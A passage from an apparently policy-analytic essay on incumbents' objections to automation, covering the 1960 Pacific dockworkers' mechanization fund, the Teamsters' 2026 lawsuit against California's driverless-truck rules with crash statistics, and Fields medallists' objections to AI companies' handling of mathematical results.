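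The agreement separated safety disputes from disputes over jobs. Men could stop work only over a genuine health or safety problem, and the union pledged not to use safety as a "gimmick". In any other dispute they had to keep working until the grievance procedure, which ended in arbitration, had settled it. If the union defied a ruling or stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day from the fund. The men could still object to "speed up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker, not higher output from a machine.

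Keesling's figures show what happened to the work.

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Cargo handled per hour (1960 = 100) | Weekly pay guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 100 | Agreed in October |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 160 | Dropped in July |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 240 | None |
| 1973 | 13.7 | 350 | 36 hours, since 1972 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 561 | 36 hours |

Trade grew so fast at first that the men worked more hours in 1966 than in 1960, so the guarantee probably cost little. When the agreement ended, 8,726 men shared the unused $10.7 million, about $1,223 each. The renewal put $34.5 million into a new fund over five years, with $13,000 for men who retired at 62 after 25 years, but it dropped the wage guarantee. Members ratified it, although four of the larger ports voted against. Containers then spread, and by 1970 the men's hours had fallen by a quarter, with no guarantee to protect their wages.

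In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years, which closed the ports for 134 days in all. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, a 1974 bulletin from the same bureau, identifies containers as the main issue. The settlement guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and probationary workers 18. The absence of a coastwide strike between 1960 and 1971 is weak evidence that the 1960 agreement worked, because there had been none between 1948 and 1960 either.

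Some of the promised money came late. In 1972 the employers agreed to pay about $800,000 to people who hadn't received the full death and disability benefit. That March the federal Pay Board, which then controlled wages, cut the agreed rise for dockworkers from 72 cents an hour to 42, and later forbade the employers to set the difference aside. The men got the other 30 cents in 1974. The 1960 agreement had allowed the employers to reduce benefits proportionally if the fund ran short.

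The lift inspectors should therefore ask the owners to pay into a trust before the number of visits falls, and to keep the guarantee for as long as the box can reduce the inspectors' hours. Most of the owners' savings come from the inspectors' wages, so two years' pay for each of the 200 would use up most of the first two years' savings. Inspectors who lose work should get the money whatever the union says about the box, because if payment depended on the union's support, the owners would be buying its silence about safety.

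It is hard to say whether the dockworkers got a fair price. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, puts the industry's savings from 1960 to 1966 at about $200 million, nearly seven times the fund. Keesling estimates almost $4.1 billion in labour savings by 1977, but he counts every hour saved since 1960, including those saved by containers, and doesn't subtract what employers spent on equipment. The men who stayed did well. Full-time registered workers earned $243,000 on average in 2024, according to the employers' Pacific Maritime Association in *Contract Highlights*. Even so, resistance to automation was again helping to delay a contract in 2023 (Air Freight News, 2023).

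People outside the agreement did less well. The 1960 fund covered only fully registered men. The workforce shrank from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, partly because the two sides restricted recruitment, so some people never got a job on the docks. Containers also let warehouse workers from another union, the Teamsters, pack cargo inland. In 1972 the dockworkers and their employers agreed on a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed near the ports. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained, and a federal judge ruled the tax illegal. A union and its employers can exclude rivals much as the dentists did, so the lift regulator should check how any deal between the inspectors and the owners would affect mechanics, trainees and tenants.

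## Two current disputes worked through: driverless vehicles and AI in mathematics

In August 2026 the Californian branch of the Teamsters, the main American truck drivers' union, sued the state over rules that allow driverless trucks on its roads. Five weeks later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accused AI companies of harming the discipline. The drivers fear for their livelihoods. The medallists have secure careers, but AI threatens the standing that comes from solving hard problems. Neither dispute is over, so nobody can yet check the procedure's verdicts on them.

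### The drivers' claims

Robotaxis and heavy trucks need separate answers. A robotaxi is an ordinary car that carries passengers, mostly around cities. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, drives mostly on highways and takes much longer to stop.

The Teamsters want the same remedy for driverless trucks and robotaxis, a law requiring a trained person on board. California's legislature passed such a bill for vehicles above 10,000 pounds in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a similar bill a year later. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed a human-operator rule for robotaxis. The California rules now in dispute let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). According to Herger's *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (2026), testing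 became legal in April 2026 over the union's opposition, and the company Kodiak received the first permit in August.

The union's case combines three of the five kinds of objection: safety, accountability and employment. The union claims that driverless vehicles do more harm per mile than vehicles with drivers. It also claims that, with nobody on board, nobody answers for a mistake or moves the vehicle out of a fire engine's way. Its third claim is that jobs will be lost, but reports differ on how many. Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) reports that the union expects around 400,000 people to lose their jobs eventually because of the truck rules, while Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that figure. The regulator should ask the union which workers it counts, and by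 what year.

### Who would control the driving

In trucking, union members do the work, and their employers might buy the driverless trucks. Robotaxis mostly take fares from people who drive for apps such as Uber, few of whom are Teamsters. These drivers need their own entry on the map, because a rule the union wins for trucks won't help them. Fire departments, insurers and other road users belong there too.

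A human-operator rule requires a person in the vehicle but sets no safety standard, so a driverless vehicle could never satisfy it, however safe it was. The 2023 bill was less absolute, because it required the vehicle department to report on safety and employment after several years, before the state could consider lifting the rule. But employment is irrelevant to whether trucks are safe. A legislature that wants to protect jobs can state that aim openly and defend the tradeoffs.

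### What the crash figures show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and notes that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, the figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones.

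The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, made a separate comparison over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates.

| Comparison | Who paid | Driverless miles | Driverless rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, injury crashes | Waymo | 271 million | 0.7 | 3.8 |
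| Robotaxis, crashes | Car insurers | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Heavy trucks | Nobody yet | Too few to compare | Unknown | Not applicable |

Both gaps are much too large to be due to chance, but the choice of comparison could still mislead. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on human drivers are easy to get, while data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through. The human rates also cover drivers in general, including drunk ones, whereas the incumbents drive for a living. If paid drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than they do on its own figures, and 37% fewer crashes on the insurers' figures.

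The evidence on deaths is thinner. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's figure for serious crashes, but deaths are rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate.

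The insurers' average can also hide poor results in a particular city. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times in autumn 2025. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a Waymo car trying to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March 2026, and another driving into floodwater in April. Waymo then recalled about 3,500 vehicles. Every car in a fleet can share the same fault, though a recall can correct it in all of them at once.

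### The swap for robotaxis and for trucks

Suppose a city had always used robotaxis, and a company proposed replacing them with human drivers who would have more than five times as many injury crashes. No council would approve that. The general claim that robotaxis are less safe than human drivers therefore fails, though a council in Austin should still ask for figures from Austin.

The bills would put a person beside the software, so the swap also means asking whether anyone would add an operator to robotaxis that had always run without one. If the cars average 12 miles an hour and an operator costs $25 an hour, staffing Waymo's 271 million miles would have cost about $565 million. If the operators had prevented all 185 injury crashes, each would have cost about $3 million to prevent. If they had prevented one in ten, which may be generous because other drivers cause many of these crashes,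 the cost would have been about $30 million each. The US transportation department values preventing a death at about $14 million, and most of these injuries were far less serious.

The swap gives no answer for trucks because nobody has the crash figures for driverless ones. Waymo's record can't fill the gap because it comes from lighter vehicles on different roads, and early tests will cover too few miles. Human-driven trucks have roughly one injury crash in three million miles. California's 2025 draft rules required 500,000 miles of testing at each stage, and a truck three times as dangerous as a human driver would probably complete a stage without injuring anyone. Human-driven trucks have about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse.

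### Whose word to take

The Teamsters would probably have opposed driverless trucks however well they drove, so the lawsuit should hardly change the regulator's estimate, just as an objection from the lift inspector who objects to most proposals should hardly change it. The regulator should discount the companies' assurances just as much, and Cruise's even more. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators.

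Objections are better evidence when they come from people with less at stake. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its way, and robotaxis don't threaten firefighters' jobs. In May 2025 Aurora, which had just begun driverless freight runs in Texas, put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said this wasn't necessary. PACCAR has no drivers' jobs to protect, but it does have a reputation to protect, so its request is only weak evidence that the truck needed someone in the seat.

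Each side also makes an argument that doesn't help it much. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports the industry's claim that driverless trucks will ease a shortage of drivers. If the shortage is real, the first trucks will displace fewer people than the union fears, but that doesn't show the trucks are safe. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union adapted to earlier technology and has now turned obstructionist. Even if it has, it could still be right about the risks of 80,000-pound driverless vehicles.

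### Remedies for the claims that survive

| Claim | Robotaxis | Heavy trucks | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fails on average, open for particular cities and for floods | No answer | For robotaxis, a crash limit in each city. For trucks, a person on board until agreed evidence arrives, with an expiry date |
| Accountability | Holds | Holds | Duties on the company, with penalties and compulsory incident reports |
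| Employment | Holds, size unknown | Holds, size unknown | Money for the drivers who lose work |

Requiring a human operator is therefore too much for robotaxis but reasonable as a temporary measure for trucks. A rule for trucks should also set a standard for the operator's attention, because having someone in the seat is not enough. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was watching a television programme on her phone.

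Accountability rules have started to appear. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency crews. The bill fits the harm because a company can comply without employing drivers. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

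Drivers who lose work need separate compensation like that which the dockworkers bargained for, but app drivers have no employer to bargain with. A levy could fund it instead. Ten cents a mile on Waymo's 271 million miles would have raised about $27 million, and the legislature could debate the rate without claiming that the levy improves safety.

The decision on trucks lacks a neutral judge. Newsom sided with the industry twice. In *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, DiFeliciantonio (2026) expects the next governor to have to balance labour concerns against a priority of the technology industry. An outside panel could decide what evidence would be enough to end the operator requirement before either side knows how the trucks will perform.

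### The mathematicians' claims

The mathematicians' dispute began well before the medallists spoke. About 60 mathematicians and other scholars met in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It makes 23 recommendations, including that authors disclose their use of AI, cite the work the AI draws on, and reserve credit and responsibility for humans. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

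On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. Three days later the mathematician Terence Tao posted the medallists' statement in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories concede that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, that it could speed up real understanding, and that their profession must adapt. They object to how companies use that ability.

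The two documents make four main claims. The intrinsic claim is that the goal of mathematics is human understanding, for which solving problems is "only a tool and proxy". The transition claim is that mass-produced proofs will crowd out the slow process in which people digest ideas and train students. The accountability claim is that companies rush out results without citing the human work behind them. The fourth claim, from Leiden, is that only humans should receive credit.

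Only the accountability claim is close to something an outsider could check. A withdrawal condition for the transition claim might use a rule of thumb from *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay written before the statement. Tao would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. If people could give such talks on most of the results a year after each big release, the medallists would have reason to withdraw the claim.

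### Did they say it before?

In Abbott's terms, the companies have taken over much of the work of finding proofs. When English law firms lost contract searches to software, they called the searches "admin" and defended judgement as their real work. Mathematicians who now call proofs a means to an end could be doing the same. Evidence that they held this view before AI threatened their work on proofs would count against that explanation.

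William Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012, wrote in a 1994 essay that mathematicians were not filling "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He measured success by whether people came to understand and think more clearly. No machine threatened his position, but he had a different stake. Critics had complained that he announced a major theorem without publishing a full proof, and the essay was partly his reply. Their complaint was much like the medallists' complaint about AI companies.

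Tao's own record supports a weaker version of the claim. His 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* listed good problem-solving as a quality in its own right, among about twenty. His August 2026 essay still lists solving unsolved problems as one goal among several. He argues there that the goals used to advance together, so mathematicians could use one as a stand-in for the rest, but that a stand-in fails once people pursue it for its own sake. Less than four weeks later he signed a statement that treats problem-solving only as a stand-in.

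Timothy Gowers, another medallist, refused to sign partly for this reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls arguing a quarter of a century ago, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He counts himself in the first group, whose temperament the statement seems to treat as wrong. So the argument that "understanding is the goal" would still count if the signatories had nothing to lose, but it is true of only some mathematicians, though many.

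The profession's conduct doesn't match the claim very well either. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded output. He writes that it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient. Fields Medals have often gone to people who solved famous problems. This is evidence that the profession has been inconsistent, but it doesn't make the principle false.

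### Running the tests on proofs

A reversal test here would vary the pace at which proofs appear. The medallists fear a faster pace, but few mathematicians would welcome a slower one than they had in 2020, so the medallists need to explain why the old pace was about right. Tao answers that the systems for refereeing, publishing and hiring developed when proofs were scarce and can't handle an abundance. That is a good reason to match the pace to what people can absorb, but it doesn't support the old pace in particular, since the profession could train more referees or reward them better.

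The economist Joshua Gans (2026) suspects that the medallists' worry comes from attachment to habit. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, he compares it with missing the pleasure of finding an unexpected book on a library shelf, which people lost when they began searching online. The comparison works for anyone who merely misses the old way of working, but less well for the training of students, because a student who never struggles with a problem may lack a skill as well as an experience.

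In one of the two useful versions of the incumbent swap, machines have always proved theorems and people offer to take over at a tiny fraction of the speed. An engineer who needs the answer would refuse, while a teacher might accept. Nobody has measured how much understanding either arrangement produces, so the swap is inconclusive.

In the other swap, a person does what OpenAI did. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another celebrated problem, in three terse papers that he never sent to a journal. Other mathematicians spent about three years writing out the details, and the profession offered him a Fields Medal. Mathematicians will evidently accept a hard-to-read proof that bypasses the usual channels. But Perelman's papers contained his method. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish in a journal the methods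 behind AlphaProof, its 2024 system for competition problems. OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems within weeks, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The objections to secrecy and volume therefore still hold after the swap, but the objection to terse proofs does not.

### Testimony from both sides

More than 7,200 people had endorsed the medallists' statement by 16 September, but they share a stake and read the same page, so the total adds little evidence, and individual cases tell us more. Tao had promoted AI for years and appeared in an OpenAI video that he now calls an "infamous advertisement" (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). His collaborations with the industry also made him ineligible to sign a separate letter, as he explains in his note to Green (2026, *Open letter from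 Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). With those ties, he gains less from becoming a critic than a colleague without them would, though he also has a medallist's standing to protect.

Gowers discloses early access to OpenAI's models and free use of its best product, but no payment. He also says that AI has removed one of the main reasons for his own research group in Cambridge, which studied how humans find proofs. His dissent is valuable because he shares the signatories' stake.

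On the other side, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concedes in his reply for Proofs and Prompts that "the true value of mathematics lies in understanding". This goes against his employer's interest, because it weakens the case for treating solved problems as the measure of progress. He also argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that people don't mourn the navigational skill that satellites replaced. The first argument is sound, but the second assumes that people want a proof only for its use, as they want a position at sea, and that is the point in dispute.

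Some evidence suggests that using AI in mathematics is compatible with understanding. In First Proof, an independent test that Tao describes, experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. Seven of the problems received at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports that working with AI under the Leiden norms improved the mathematicians' relationships with colleagues and their understanding of the subject. They chose to work this way, so their experience may not be typical, but it shows that the harm isn't inevitable.

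### Credit, citation and the companies' replies

The Leiden rule on authorship keeps both responsibility and credit with humans, and the two need different verdicts. Keeping responsibility with humans fits the harm closely, since a named person can correct an error or answer for a missing citation. Keeping credit with humans excludes machines whatever they contribute, which is a sign of territory on the map. The rule isn't new, though. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken took the credit for proving the four-colour theorem, although a computer had checked their many cases. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has named his computer as a co-author for decades, but few colleagues have followed him. Earlier computers supplied labour more than ideas, so past practice doesn't settle who should get credit now. Credit also decides who gets jobs, so part of the claim to it is about distribution,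 and young mathematicians have the most at stake.

Better citation would only partly protect credit for human mathematicians. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians cite the results they use directly but not the older results behind those. As machine-made proofs become more common, human work will more often be among the older results that go uncited, even if every paper cites correctly.

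OpenAI has accepted some of the criticism in practice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the company's October 2026 release, which included many computer-checkable proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the number of problems attempted and estimates of computing cost. The company promised better citations and exposition, and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. It also said it would keep acting on feedback and update its standards for announcing major results. The promise of better citations implies that the present ones fall short, but doesn't show how often.

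| Claim | Verdict | What would answer or repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding is the goal | Principled, and true of many mathematicians but not all | Journals and employers could reward exposition and refereeing |
| Mass-produced proofs will damage understanding | No answer | A yearly check of how many AI results people can explain |
| Companies rush results out without proper citation | Upheld in part, rate unknown | Sampling the papers, with methods and citations due at release |
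| Only humans should take responsibility | Upheld | A named person answers for each paper |
| Only humans should get credit | No answer | An argument about what credit is for |

Nobody can decide the contested rows for both sides. Mathematicians control the journals and hiring committees, and companies control what they release and when. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Gowers and one of the 25 signatories, Martin Hairer, are unpaid and publish their recommendations. But the group has no power over any company, and OpenAI has said the group won't advise on the pace of the company's mathematical research, according to a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*. A mathematician who thinks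 the pace is the problem can complain to the group, but the group can't rule on the complaint.
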